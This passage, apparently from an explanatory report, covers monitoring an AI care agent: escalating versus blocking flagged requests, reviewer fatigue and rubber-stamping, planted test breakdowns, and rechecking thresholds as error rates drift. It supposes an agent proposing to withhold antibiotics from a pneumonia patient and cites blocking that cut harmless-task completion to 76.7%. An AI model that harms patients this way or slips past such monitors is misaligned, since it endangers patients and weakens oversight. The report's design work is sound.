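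*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, tells operators to escalate when flags exceed reviewers' capacity because "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". This rules out approving the excess flags automatically, but escalation only helps if someone else is available to review them. Blocking every uncertain case can also prevent harmless tasks from being completed. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of an agent's earlier steps from their software and had it block every case it couldn't judge, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

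The operator can choose between the two defaults by weighing the risk of delay, just as they do when setting the threshold. A flag at the middle setting has a 1.9% chance of being real, so the request should wait unless the delay is more likely than that to cause equally serious harm. The hearing aid request can therefore wait, but a request about a severe infection may not be able to.

Neither default helps the woman with pneumonia if the agent has proposed withholding antibiotics, because she goes untreated either way. The operator has to specify what happens in the meantime, such as starting treatment and calling the doctor on duty. For easily reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead but the user can still undo it. This would suit a change of appointment time if somebody is likely to see the countdown.

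A blocking default protects patients only if tired reviewers leave flags unanswered instead of approving them. The operator can encourage this by making "pass to a colleague" a single click and requiring a short reason for approval. Reviewers might still paste the same reason every time, but planted cases would help detect this.

### Choosing and rechecking a threshold

Evidence that a threshold works becomes less reliable with age. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a method that uses audits of past cases to decide how many new ones software may approve on its own. The faster the operator thinks error rates might be changing, the fewer cases the software may approve. On three historical datasets, the method automated 67% to 84% of cases when error rates were assumed to be stable, and none when they were assumed to change by 10% per period.

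Assuming too little change can be dangerous. In a stress test where the error rate had risen just above the permitted limit, an operator who assumed no change would have wrongly authorised automation up to 99.96% of the time. An operator who allowed accurately for change would have done so at most about 4% of the time.

For the care agent, an operator could choose and recheck the threshold as follows:

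1. Sort requests by the harm a wrong decision could do, and by whether anyone could undo it in time. For each group, decide what happens to the patient while a flag waits.
2. Write standing rules for conflicts that the health system can settle in advance, and test them on past requests.
3. Run known breakdowns and a large sample of ordinary requests through the detector and any second stage. For several thresholds, record the number of flags a day and the share of breakdowns among them.
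4. Plant known breakdowns of many kinds at random times, and measure how many the reviewers catch at different workloads.
5. For each threshold, multiply the breakdowns flagged by the share that reviewers catch at that workload. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost from missed breakdowns, delays and reviewers' time. If the remaining misses are still unacceptable, add reviewers or stop the agent from settling those requests.
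6. Audit some requests that score just below the threshold. At the strictest setting, 20 a day from the band down to the middle setting would reveal a missed breakdown about every two weeks.
7. Repeat the measurements on a fixed schedule, and immediately after a change in the law, the forms, the detector or the staff. If flags suddenly exceed what reviewers can handle, reduce the agent's workload until someone has found out why, and leave the threshold where it is.
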